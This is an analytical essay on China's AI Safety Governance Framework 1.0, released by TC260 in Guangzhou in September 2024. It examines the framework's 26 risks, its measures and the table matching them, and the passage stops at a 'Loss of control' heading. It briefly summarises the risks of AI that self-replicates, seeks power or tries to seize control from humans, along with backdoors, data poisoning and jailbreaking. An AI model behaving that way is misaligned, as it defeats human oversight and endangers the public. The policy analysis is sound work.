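# China Cybersecurity Week 2024 in Guangzhou and the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0

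## The Guangzhou event and the committee behind the framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 is a Chinese policy document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and proposes measures against them. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, released it on 9 September 2024 in Guangzhou, Guangdong province, during China Cybersecurity Week, an annual public campaign. The framework is not binding, but it matters because TC260 also drafts the technical requirements that Chinese regulators use to decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

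### Cybersecurity Week 2024

The first Cybersecurity Week took place in 2014. The hosts of the 2024 edition included the Ministry of Education, the Communist Party's Publicity Department and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, according to *China launches Cybersecurity Week with focus on people* (2024), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is the party's name for the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

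Accounts of the week differ on its dates because the opening ceremony and public expo began before the official start. The official dates were 9 to 15 September, as Xinhua's *China Cybersecurity Week to open on Sept. 9* (2024) reported from a government announcement. The opening ceremony took place on Sunday 8 September, and the expo ran from 7 to 12 September, according to CNNIC's *CN and .中国 Featured at the 2024 China Cybersecurity Week Expo* (2024).

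At the ceremony in Nansha, a district of Guangzhou, Guangdong party chief Huang Kunming called for stronger security technology and for action against online misinformation and cyberbullying. Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the CAC, spoke about critical infrastructure and data security. In the China Daily report *Cybersecurity to be further refined*, Qiu (2024) connects the event with a resolution of the party's Central Committee that July, after which China set out to strengthen its oversight of AI. Hong Kong and Macao sent delegations for the first time. Their governments signed a memorandum on cybersecurity with Guangdong's cyberspace regulator, according to the Hong Kong government's *SITI attends opening ceremony of 2024 China Cybersecurity Week* (2024).

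Much of the rest of the event was a trade fair. At the expo, China Southern Power Grid showed a robot dog that inspects a 220-kilovolt power station. The company says the robot has cut manual inspections by more than 80%. CNNIC, which manages China's national domain names, ran a quiz about them. The organisers also planned recruitment, investment and matchmaking sessions and invited more than 300 companies, investors and research institutions.

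The main forum followed on Monday 9 September. TC260 released the framework there, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The Hong Kong government's *Commissioner for Digital Policy attends Cybersecurity Technology Summit* (2024) records that Tony Wong, Hong Kong's Commissioner for Digital Policy, spoke that day at the "Cybersecurity Technology Summit", which appears to be the same event.

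### TC260 and the CAC

The Standardization Administration of China, the national standards agency, formed TC260. The committee is the Chinese counterpart of an international subcommittee on information security, and a state institute for electronics standards runs its secretariat, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a notice from ANSI, the American national standards body.

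The standards agency gives TC260 its formal standing, but the committee's influence comes from the CAC, the internet regulator, which steers it. SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, published the agenda of a March 2026 TC260 meeting at which Wang Jingtao spoke as both deputy director of the CAC and chairman of TC260. An official of the State Administration for Market Regulation, which includes the standards agency, also spoke. Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 simply as an organisation under the CAC, and write that the CAC guided the work on the framework.

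FIIA's *China's approach to AI standardisation* (2024) explains that a technical standard has no legal force at first, but that a government can make it compulsory by writing it into law or regulation. In February 2024, TC260 had come close to making a text compulsory even though it was not a national standard.

That text was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It supports a set of government rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, and it applies to companies that offer such AI to the public in mainland China. In an appendix the committee lists 31 risks:

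- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", among them incitement to subvert the state, promotion of terrorism, and pornography
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as infringement of intellectual property
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of quality, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which count where the service is a sensitive one like medical information

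The committee set numerical thresholds for these. A company may not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". When a company samples its model's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

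Developers of public chatbots and image generators have to register with the government, and the safety assessment for registration tests their models on the risks in TC260's list, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Regulators also get access to the model before launch. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024.

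In one sentence of the February document, TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document includes no test for these dangers, since the sentence is in chapter 4 and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. The list of 31 risks doesn't include malware, weapons or self-copying either. The document is more specific about supply chains, and requires providers to assess whether their supply of chips, software and computing power is continuous and stable. TC260 returned to all of these subjects six months later in Framework 1.0.

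### The Global AI Governance Initiative

The framework also has a diplomatic origin in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, an international summit that China hosts (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In the initiative's full text, the government calls for AI that stays under human control, testing based on levels of risk, and an equal right for all countries to develop the technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). It opposes exclusive blocs and disruption of the AI supply chain, and it supports talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

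At a TC260 meeting in early November 2023, Gao Lin, director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed using the Initiative as a guide for developing standards, according to SESEC. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) states in its opening lines that its purpose is to implement the Initiative. It also repeats some of the Initiative's wording, including the complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the global AI supply chain.

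### Legal status

Zhang, a lawyer at Fieldfisher in Beijing, describes Framework 1.0 in the overview *China* as a general risk assessment and guidance for the different parties involved. It is not a law, regulation or national standard, and Concordia AI also writes that it is not a formal standard. The February document was not a national standard at the time either, but the registration procedure backed it, and the framework has no comparable backing. A company breaks no rule by ignoring the framework itself, but it may well break one of the data and privacy laws that the framework tells companies to obey.

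Some early coverage made the framework's proposals sound like new obligations. One example is the headline of a same-day report from MLex, a regulatory news service, *China introduces key management regimes in governance framework for AI safety* (2024). The "regimes" are proposals. For instance, TC260 recommends requiring powerful AI systems to be registered, but another body would have to write that rule.

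### "Safety" or "security"

The Chinese title contains the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either "safety" or "security". *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of the national standard that grew out of TC260's February document. According to its translator's note, English speakers in the field use "safety" for accidents and unforeseen problems and "security" for deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title, but CSET's translators changed it to "safety".

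The reverse happened with the framework. TC260 chose "safety" for the official English title, while Xinhua reported on a "security governance framework" and Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, also used "security". Xinhua gave no reason, but the most likely one is habit. Concordia AI points out that the official English version of the July 2024 party resolution has AI "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had "security", so the newer usage was only about two months old when reporters covered the Guangzhou event. Writing about a cybersecurity committee at a cybersecurity event may also have led them to use "security".

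This difference in wording does not reflect a difference in policy. Xinhua switches to "safety" and "safe development" later in the same short report. The framework covers both accidental problems, such as false model output, and deliberate ones, such as attackers tampering with training data. TC260 uses both words in the body of its English text, where one passage is headed "Safety and security risks".

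### Plan and principles

The document has six numbered parts. The principles come first, then a short outline, then the list of risks, which TC260 divides into those that come from the technology itself and those that come from its use. The fourth part contains technical measures for developers, service providers and users to take against these risks. The fifth contains governance measures, which also involve government agencies and industry associations. The last part contains safety guidelines for four audiences: developers of models and algorithms, service providers, users in key areas, and the general public.

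There are four principles, and the official English makes them harder to follow than they need to be.

- **"Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety."** The authorities leave room for research and new products, and step in when a risk threatens national security, the public interest or people's legal rights.
- **"Identify risks with agile governance."** Officials keep watching how the technology changes and adjust the measures quickly.
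- **"Integrate technology and management for coordinated response."** Engineering fixes and organisational rules go together, and everyone in the chain, from the developer to the user, carries a share of the responsibility.
- **"Promote openness and cooperation for joint governance and shared benefits."** Countries exchange good practice and work towards a global system for governing AI.

A list of general aims stands above these, and two of them are in tension. TC260 wants to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", but in the next line it makes the prevention of risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". It does not explain which aim takes priority when they conflict, as they would if a safety test delayed a product by six months. The phrase "equal emphasis on development and security", which TC260 took from the Initiative, does not settle this either.

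### How officials presented it

Gao Lin had urged the committee to work from the Initiative. According to MLex, Gao counted the framework among the year's "landmark achievements" in the government's work on AI governance, and said that it refined and deepened three ideas from the Initiative: tiered classification, agile governance and shared governance. The framework does develop tiered classification. The Initiative has part of a sentence on the subject, whereas TC260 proposes sorting AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and testing them according to risk. The framework adds less on agile governance, since its principle mostly restates the Initiative's idea.

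TC260 was slightly more modest about its own work. Qiu reported that the committee called the framework "essential technical guidance" and a significant step towards getting the whole of society to work on AI security. A committee official told Xinhua that it would help create a safe, reliable, fair and transparent environment for AI. These are the committee's hopes for the framework, and none includes a target or date that would allow it to be checked.

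The committee also said it expected the framework to promote international cooperation, and it published an English version alongside the Chinese one. The choice of venue, however, suggests a mainly domestic audience. Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0, which was released at the 2025 Cybersecurity Week, call the event "a thoroughly domestic event" and note that China could have waited a week for the United Nations General Assembly. They conclude that the main readers are Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers. The same reasoning fits the first version, which TC260 launched at a forum on cybersecurity technology during the 2024 event.

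## The 26 risks and how they are sorted

The third part of the framework is a list of 26 risks, each with a title and a paragraph of one to three sentences. TC260 divides them into 13 "inherent" risks, which come from the technology itself, and 13 "application" risks, which come from its use. The Chinese word for "inherent" is *neisheng* (内生), literally "arising from within". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), written in the week of the release, describes the first category as dangers that belong to AI by its nature and the second as dangers from its misuse or abuse.

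The third category, "derivative" risks, first appeared in version 2.0 of the framework, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) confirms. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* wrongly attributes it to version 1.0.

The inherent risks fall into three groups:

| Group | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Models and algorithms (3.1.1) | a. Explainability | Developers cannot follow how a deep-learning model reaches its output, so errors are hard to correct or to trace to anyone. |
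| | b. Bias and discrimination | Designers' prejudices or poor data lead to discriminatory output, for example about ethnicity, religion, nationality or region. |
| | c. Robustness | Performance drops or decisions go wrong when conditions change or someone interferes with the system. |
| | d. Stealing and tampering | Outsiders copy or alter a model's inner workings, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. |
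| | e. Unreliable output | The model "hallucinates", which means that it produces false or unreasonable content in the form of fact. |
| | f. Adversarial attack | An attacker makes small, calculated changes to an input so that the model gets it wrong. |
| Data (3.1.2) | a. Illegal collection and use | Companies gather data without consent or misuse personal information. |
| | b. Improper content and poisoning | Training data contains illegal, false or biased material, or attackers "poison" it by slipping in errors for the model to learn. |
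| | c. Unregulated annotation | The people who label training data have incomplete guidelines, lack the skill or make mistakes. |
| | d. Leakage | Personal or other data gets out through poor handling, unauthorised access or an attack. |
| Systems (3.1.3) | a. Defects and backdoors | The software tools and platforms for building and running AI contain flaws or deliberate hidden entrances. |
| | b. Computing infrastructure | Attackers use up computing resources, or a security threat spreads from one part of the infrastructure to another. |
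| | c. Supply chain security | Foreign restrictions cut off chips, software and tools. |

The application risks fall into four:

| Group | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace (3.2.1) | a. Information and content safety | Generated content spreads falsehoods and bias, exposes private data or infringes rights. |
| | b. Confusing facts, misleading users and bypassing authentication | People cannot tell AI output from the real thing, and fakes get past face and voice recognition. |
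| | c. Leakage through improper use | Staff type work or business secrets into an AI service. |
| | d. Abuse for cyberattacks | Attackers use AI to automate hacking or make it more efficient. |
| | e. Flaws passed on through reuse | A flaw in a foundation model, a general model that others adapt, carries over into the products they build on it. |
| Real-world (3.2.2) | a. Economic and social security | AI errors or breakdowns in finance, energy, transport or medicine harm people, property or the economy. |
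| | b. Illegal and criminal activities | Criminals use AI to learn techniques, hide what they do and make tools, for example in terrorism, gambling or the drug trade. |
| | c. Misuse of dual-use items and technologies | Non-experts get help with weapons of mass destruction, or someone designs cyber weapons. |
| Cognitive (3.2.3) | a. "Information cocoons" | Personalised services show people more and more of what they already like or believe. |
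| | b. Cognitive warfare | Someone uses fake news, extremist content and social media bots to shape what a population believes or to interfere in another country. |
| Ethical (3.2.4) | a. Discrimination and the "intelligence divide" | Profiling leads to unequal treatment of social groups, and the gap in AI between regions widens. |
| | b. Traditional social order | AI changes whole industries, along with people's attitudes to employment, having children and education. |
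| | c. AI becoming uncontrollable in the future | AI gains resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. |

### Five dangers in TC260's wording

Two entries in the cyberspace group cover false and illegal content. Under information and content safety, TC260 writes that AI-generated content can lead to false information, discrimination, privacy leaks and infringement, which threaten "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". It adds that a model without robust safeguards may produce illegal or damaging material when a user's input is harmful.

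The neighbouring entry covers the difficulty of telling real content from generated content. Without clear labels, users may not know that they are dealing with an AI or where content comes from, and so may misjudge whether it is true. TC260 also includes in this entry realistic fake images, audio and video that defeat face and voice recognition. This is a different problem because the fake only has to fool an automated system, such as a bank's login check, and not a person.

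Under supply chain security, TC260 notes that the AI industry depends on a highly globalised supply chain. It warns that some countries may hold back development elsewhere by limiting exports or blocking access to technology, and so "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain". This could cause shortages of chips, software and tools. TC260 names no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The subject was fairly new in TC260's documents. The committee added a supply chain requirement to its generative AI document only between the draft of October 2023 and the final text of February 2024.

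The entry on cyberattacks lists what AI can help an attacker do: find and exploit vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code, send phishing emails, scan networks and carry out social engineering (tricking people into giving access). TC260 expects attacks to require less skill and defence to become harder.

"Dual-use" items are those with both civilian and military uses. TC260 worries about AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to design, synthesise, acquire or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles. The same entry covers the design of cyber weapons that can hit a wide range of targets by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. TC260 counts all of this as a threat to national security, economic security and public health.

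The framework covers loss of control in a single sentence, which is 32 words long in the official English. TC260 names five things that AI might do as the technology develops: acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power, and attempt "to seize control from humans". The list does not include deception or self-modification, which the committee had mentioned alongside self-replication in February.

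In its newsletter AI Safety in China, Concordia AI identifies dual-use misuse and AI becoming uncontrollable as the risks most relevant to frontier safety, which deals with severe harm from the most capable systems.

### Where the sorting breaks down

TC260 sorts the inherent risks by cause (the model, the data or the system) and the application risks by where the harm occurs (online, in the physical world, in people's minds or in society). The same problem can therefore appear in several entries, so the list covers fewer than 26 distinct dangers. Hallucination, for example, is an inherent risk of models, but false information also comes under content safety, and hallucinations in self-driving or medical diagnosis appear among the real-world risks. Four entries mention discrimination.

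Overlap of this kind is common in risk lists and does little harm by itself. It matters more here because TC260 ends the document with a table that matches each risk to measures, so where a risk is listed affects which measures the committee recommends for it.

Supply chain security is the entry that most clearly doesn't fit its category. An export ban is a decision by a foreign government, not a risk that arises from within the technology, and it doesn't change how well a chip works. The placement makes most sense if TC260 counts chips and software as parts of an AI system, so that dependence on imports becomes a weakness of the system. Even then, this entry is about having too little AI, while almost all the others are about harm from AI or attacks on it.

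The entry makes more sense as diplomacy, since TC260 took a complaint from the Global AI Governance Initiative and listed it as a risk. It also did this with cognitive warfare. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order", and the framework's entry uses nearly the same words.

Loss of control has the opposite problem, because an AI that copies itself and seeks power is dangerous even if nobody misuses it. This risk would fit better among the inherent risks of models, but TC260 files it under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to having children. The Initiative instead lists human control among the duties of research and development bodies, next to explainability and accurate data, and covers ethics in a separate passage.

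It is also the only one of the 26 risks with "in the future" in its title. Some caution about timing was reasonable in 2024, but the phrase applies equally to everything in the entry. That includes self-awareness, which has no agreed test, and a model's ability to copy itself onto another computer, which developers can already test.

Listing loss of control last is weak evidence that TC260 took the danger lightly. The committee does not say that the order reflects importance, and the subject had not had a separate entry before. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk on Concordia AI's research, Ng points out that the first draft of a national standard based on the February document, released in May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks. Four months later, the framework included loss of control again, with a title and a rough definition.

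The framework lists automatic discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities twice, as a cyberspace risk under "abuse for cyberattacks" and as a real-world risk under dual-use misuse. TC260 seems to distinguish the two by scale, with phishing and password cracking in the first entry and weapons against many targets in the second, but it doesn't define the boundary. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software fits both entries, and whether it counts as a tool for crime or a weapon depends on who uses it and against whom.

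The entry on content safety is difficult for a different reason. It combines concerns that most governments share with one specific to China's political system. "Ideological security" is a Chinese political term for protecting the Communist Party's ideology against rival ideas. TC260 does not define the term and lists it in the same sentence as people's lives and property. A fake video used to empty someone's bank account and an essay that questions party rule could both be examples of this one risk. The February document is far more specific. Nearly all of its 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to defamation, would fit within this one entry of the framework.

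### What the list leaves out

TC260 does not rank the 26 risks or estimate how likely any of them is or how much damage it would do. It also cites no incidents or research that a reader could use to rank them. It calls the risks from misuse of dual-use technology "serious" and those from software backdoors and supply disruptions "significant", but does not explain whether "serious" is worse.

Ranking such risks is difficult but possible, and Chinese researchers have since tried it. *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division into inherent and application risks to large language models, and uses a scoring matrix to grade the risks as high, medium or low. According to a later issue of AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that the danger of loss of control exists but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered it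 unlikely in the near term.

The list is unranked, so it gives an essay-writing tool that reinforces its users' opinions the same standing as a model that helps someone make a nerve agent. The two are unlikely to be treated equally in practice. Sheehan and Singer, writing about version 2.0, treat the party's order of priorities as an open question, but note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. That fits the committee's record, since its February document sets pass marks for content but none for weapons.

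The framework has no entry on how armed forces use AI, although the Initiative calls for a prudent approach to military AI. It also has no entry on the electricity that AI consumes. Job losses come up only indirectly, through changing "views on employment", which Sheehan and Singer call a brief and ambiguous reference. The list of risks also omits addiction and excessive use of AI, which is stranger because TC260 advises the public, near the end of the document, to protect minors from both.

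TC260 also sets no thresholds. It does not say how much help with a weapon counts as "greatly reducing" the skill required, or how much independence makes an AI uncontrollable. A company whose model copied itself during a test could not tell from the entry whether this was the risk TC260 describes or only an early sign of it.

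## The measures, followed through five risks

TC260 responds to the 26 risks with 21 technical measures, ten governance measures and 35 guidelines. The table at the end of the document matches the risks to the technical and governance measures but leaves out the guidelines.

### The three layers

The committee addresses the technical measures to developers, service providers and users jointly and does not divide the work among them, although some tasks can be done by only one group. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model, for example, has no control over the training data.

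| Group | Technical measures |
|---|---|
| Models and algorithms (4.1.1) | (a) Make AI more explainable and predictable. (b) Follow secure development standards to remove flaws and discriminatory tendencies. |
| Data (4.1.2) | (a) Obey the rules on collecting and using data. (b) Protect intellectual property. (c) Keep sensitive data on weapons out of training. (d) Protect sensitive personal data and "important data". (e) Use accurate and diverse data. (f) Obey the rules on cross-border data and export controls. |
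| Systems (4.1.3) | (a) Disclose how AI works and its risks, and label its output. (b) Protect platforms that host several models. (c) Keep computing platforms running. (d) Check the supply chain and repair flaws. |
| Cyberspace (4.2.1) | (a) Protect a running model from interference and tampering. (b) Put safeguards on the output of sensitive data. |
| Real-world (4.2.2) | (a) Limit services to a set scope and remove features open to abuse. (b) Trace what AI systems are finally used for. |
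| Cognitive (4.2.3) | (a) Detect false or unexpected output. (b) Prevent abuse of systems that profile users. (c) Develop ways to detect AI-generated content. |
| Ethical (4.2.4) | (a) Filter data and check output to prevent discrimination. (b) Have emergency controls for AI in key sectors. |

Most of these measures are a sentence or two long and give a goal but no method. Four of them (4.1.2 a, d and f, and 4.2.1 b) mainly tell companies to follow existing rules, which can still be demanding. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), a law firm's summary, notes that Chinese data law relies mainly on consent and requires companies to disclose exhaustively how they process data. "Important data", which may affect national security or public interests, cannot leave the country without government approval, so developers who want to train on it would have to keep their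 servers in China.

The governance measures are mostly work for the state and for industry as a whole:

- **5.1:** sort AI systems by type and risk, and register some of them
- **5.2:** make AI services traceable
- **5.3:** write more specific data and privacy rules for AI
- **5.4:** develop ethics reviews, copyright rules and high-quality datasets
- **5.5:** strengthen the supply chain
- **5.6:** organise research on explainability
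- **5.7:** share information about threats and prepare for emergencies
- **5.8:** train specialists in AI safety
- **5.9:** educate the public, encourage industry to regulate itself, and take complaints
- **5.10:** cooperate with other countries, including on an AI institution at the United Nations

Most sentences in this part of the official English version begin with "We should". The Chinese text from TC260 mostly omits the subject in these sentences. Neither version assigns a task to a specific ministry or sets a deadline for any of the ten measures.

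The guidelines are clearer about who should act. Developers get ten, which include conducting ethics reviews, running regular safety tests with written reports, and being able to return a commercial product to an earlier version. Service providers also get ten, under which they should publish what their products can and cannot do, monitor risks in real time, report incidents to the "competent authorities", and write contracts that let them cut off a customer who misuses the service. Users in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, get nine, ranging from using strong passwords to keeping AI under human control. The public gets six, mostly ordinary consumer advice, such as reading the terms of service and not typing in sensitive information unnecessarily.

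*Facing AI, Employing A Safe Approach* (Ma, 2024), an article for the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, advises companies to build the guidelines into their daily work and set up internal reviews and reporting. This is sensible for a company that expects binding rules later.

### How the closing table works

The governance column of the table has large merged cells, each of which covers a whole block of risks. Ma reproduces the table with these blocks intact. Each of the ten governance measures appears exactly once:

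- model and algorithm risks: 5.4 and 5.6
- data risks: 5.3
- system risks: 5.5 and 5.7
- all 13 application risks: 5.1, 5.2, 5.8, 5.9 and 5.10

The governance column is a rough guide at best, because TC260 recommends the same five measures for the risk of a terrorist seeking a nuclear weapon as for the risk of an employee typing business secrets into a chatbot.

The technical column is more specific, but TC260 matches each risk only to measures from the corresponding group. A cyberspace risk, for example, gets cyberspace measures, even where a measure from another group would be more useful. This explains most of the strange results in the five cases below.

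It doesn't account for all of them. The entry on AI errors in finance, transport and medicine lists only measure 4.2.2 (b), which covers tracing end use to prevent things like weapons manufacture. It's hard to see how tracing end use would help a patient with a wrong diagnosis. Measure 4.2.2 (a), on keeping a system within its intended scope, would fit much better, so the letter (b) may be a mistake.

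A company can use any measure against any risk, but readers who use the table as a checklist will miss some of the framework's best measures against the risks.

### Registration above a missing threshold

Measure 5.1 could be the most important in the document. TC260 wants to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as systems used in specific industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage from design to maintenance. The committee gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't list the industries.

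It doesn't say what to measure either. "Computing" could refer to the calculations used to train a model or to the hardware that runs it. The other criterion is even less clear, since the word in the Chinese TC260 text, *tuili* (推理), can mean either "reasoning", which would call for a test of how well the model thinks, or "inference" (running a finished model), which would call for a count of computing capacity.

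Other governments had already set thresholds based on computing power. In the United States, developers had to report models trained with 10^26 calculations, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published the same month as the framework. A Chinese version of the story adds that the European Union had set its threshold at 10^25 and that China was also considering a measure based on computing power. Critics called such thresholds arbitrary, with some reason, but a developer can at least work out whether its model is above or below one.

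DLA Piper reads 5.1 as a possible relaxation. It says China currently requires all AI systems to be assessed and approved, whereas under 5.1 only those above the threshold or in listed industries would need approval. This reading seems doubtful, because TC260 doesn't propose to abolish any existing procedure and the Chinese text refers to registration and filing (登记备案), not approval. The existing duty is also narrower than DLA Piper suggests. According to the Guangzhou city government's guide to algorithm and model filing, it applies to generative AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.

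Measure 5.1 would more likely add a second trigger to the existing one. The current procedure already covers many models. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts more than 200 registered in the capital alone, 30% of the national total. But the procedure could miss a very powerful model that a company used only for its own research, because the model would have no public users to influence. A threshold based on computing power would cover it.

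### AI-generated content

The framework addresses false content mainly through labelling. In 4.1.3 (a), TC260 asks for clear labels on AI output. In 5.2, it also proposes digital certificates for AI systems that serve the public, along with standards for "explicit and implicit" labels. An explicit label is visible to people, such as a line of text under a picture, while an implicit label is hidden in the file for software to read. The labelling rules would cover both the places where people create content and the channels through which it spreads.

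Someone who sees a labelled video of a flood knows that a machine made it, and a social media platform could read the hidden label even after someone had cropped out the visible one. The authorities also acted on labelling sooner than on the other measures. Sheehan and Singer report that some labelling standards were in force by October 2025.

However, a label shows where content came from, not whether it is true, so an accurate AI summary carries the same label as an invented scandal. A fraudster who runs a private copy of a model can also leave the label off, and viewers who are used to labels may trust the unlabelled fake more. A visible label does not help when a fraudster uses a cloned voice to pass a bank's voice check. A hidden label might, but only if the fraudster's software adds it and the bank's system checks for it.

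In the table, TC260 does not match either content risk to 4.1.3 (a). That measure is in the systems group, so it is matched to software defects and backdoors, and labeling a picture does very little against those. TC260 matches both content risks to 4.2.1 (a), which covers protecting a running model from interference and tampering, and to 5.2, as part of the block of governance measures.

The match with 4.2.1 (a) makes some sense for illegal content. TC260 uses the same Chinese phrase, 安全防护机制 ("security protection mechanism"), in the measure and in its earlier sentence about harmful prompts. It probably has safety filters in mind, but it doesn't say what they should block. DLA Piper reads the framework as encouraging companies to screen out material at odds with China's "core ideology of socialism". That is a fair inference given Chinese content law, but none of the 21 technical measures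 mentions socialism.

Measure 4.2.3 (a), on detecting untruthful output, would also be useful here, but TC260 matches it only to cognitive warfare. A company looking up the risk of ordinary false content in the table would not find this measure.

### Cut-off chip supplies

For supply chain security, the table lists 4.1.3 (d) and governance measures 5.5 and 5.7. In 4.1.3 (d), TC260 asks companies to "fully consider" the security of their chips, software, tools, computing infrastructure and data sources, and to track and repair flaws. In 5.5, it calls for open-source technology, joint development of AI chips and software, and a wider range of suppliers.

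A company that followed 4.1.3 (d) would know which of its components a foreign government could cut off. That is useful, but the measure adds little to the supply check in the February document. Half of it is about repairing software flaws, which protects a system from hackers but does not help a company replace a chip that its supplier is no longer allowed to sell.

Measure 5.5 is the more serious response. Open-source software is good protection against an embargo, because a foreign government can't easily take back code that thousands of people have already copied. The supply of chips is much harder to protect. Publishing a chip design doesn't produce the factory or equipment needed to make it, and a wider choice of suppliers is of limited use if the restrictions cover all the suppliers of the best chips. TC260 sets no target for domestic production, offers no money or stockpile, and doesn't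 say how a developer should manage with fewer chips in the meantime. A standards committee can't make industrial policy of that kind, so the framework could hardly have solved this problem.

The committee's position on export controls is a little awkward because it objects to other countries' restrictions but, in 4.1.2 (f), tells companies that supply models or algorithms abroad to comply with export control requirements. China may well see a difference between controls that protect its security and controls that hold back its development, but the framework doesn't explain how to tell them apart.

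### AI-aided cyberattacks

The table is least helpful on the use of AI in cyberattacks, for which it lists only one technical measure, 4.2.1 (a). TC260 asks there for a mechanism to stop anyone from interfering or tampering with a model while it runs, so that its output stays reliable.

That protects the model from attackers, but there is also a risk that attackers will use the model against someone else. A criminal who asks a chatbot for a convincing phishing email doesn't need to tamper with anything, and benefits if the output is reliable.

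On a more generous reading, interference could include jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's safeguards with misleading prompts. Then 4.2.1 (a) would cover a user who tricks a model into writing malware, but it still wouldn't cover a model that writes malware for anyone who asks.

The document has better measures elsewhere. In 4.2.2 (a), TC260 tells companies to remove features that people might abuse. The guidelines for service providers include real-time monitoring (6.2 f) and a contractual right to end the service when a customer misuses it (6.2 i). With these, a provider could notice that an account was scanning thousands of networks and shut it down. The table doesn't connect any of these measures with cyberattacks. The governance block does include 5.1, in which TC260 calls for requirements on specific users and uses to prevent abuse but leaves others to write them. The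 table matches measure 5.7, on sharing threat information, only to system risks.

Automated hacking is listed under two risks, so the safeguards for the same model could depend on which entry a company looks up. A tool that finds and exploits software flaws is covered by measures 4.2.2 (a) and (b) if it counts as a cyber weapon, which is a dual-use risk, but only by 4.2.1 (a) if it counts as an aid to ordinary cyberattacks.

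These measures leave open how to treat legitimate users. Security staff need to find flaws to fix them, so a provider that removed the feature altogether would also weaken defenders. TC260 doesn't discuss giving vetted professionals more access than the public, or any other way to separate the two groups.

### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The measures fit this risk better. TC260 matches it to the limits on services and features in 4.2.2 (a) and to 4.2.2 (b). Under 4.2.2 (b), companies should get better at tracing the end use of their systems to prevent uses such as making nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.

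Limits on scope work well for narrow products. The operator of an airline's customer service bot can block discussion of nerve agents without making the bot less useful. A general chatbot is harder to limit because its intended scope is almost everything, including chemistry homework.

The recommendation to trace end use is also hard to carry out. A company that sells laboratory equipment can ask who the buyer is and where the machine will go. A chatbot provider sees only questions, and a student's question about growing bacteria looks much the same as a terrorist's. Tracing would require the provider to know who its users are, keep records of their requests and have someone qualified review the suspicious ones. The committee doesn't mention any of these steps, or the privacy users would lose.

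It also conflicts with 5.5. When a developer releases a model under open-source terms, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, and the developer can no longer see how they use it or remove a feature. TC260 recommends open release to protect against embargoes and end-use tracing to protect against weapons, but it doesn't acknowledge that open release makes tracing nearly impossible.

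Measure 4.1.2 (c) is the one that would still work after an open release. Under it, developers should keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. A model that wasn't trained on a synthesis route is less likely to provide one, whoever runs it. But the committee doesn't define "sensitive", and much of the relevant knowledge is in ordinary biology and chemistry textbooks. A model connected to a search engine could also look up what its developer left out. Version 2.0 of the framework does raise this problem, according to Sheehan and Singer.

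The table lists measure 4.1.2 (c) under poisoned or improper training data and under data leakage. This has some logic, because weapons data is improper content and a model that learned it could leak it. But a company that looked up weapons misuse would not find the one measure that deals with what the model has learned.

The framework does not specifically call for developers to test whether their models can help someone build a weapon. Guideline 6.1 (g) calls for regular safety tests across "all kinds of application scenarios", which could include weapons, but a developer could comply fully by asking its model only about discrimination and privacy.

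### Loss of control

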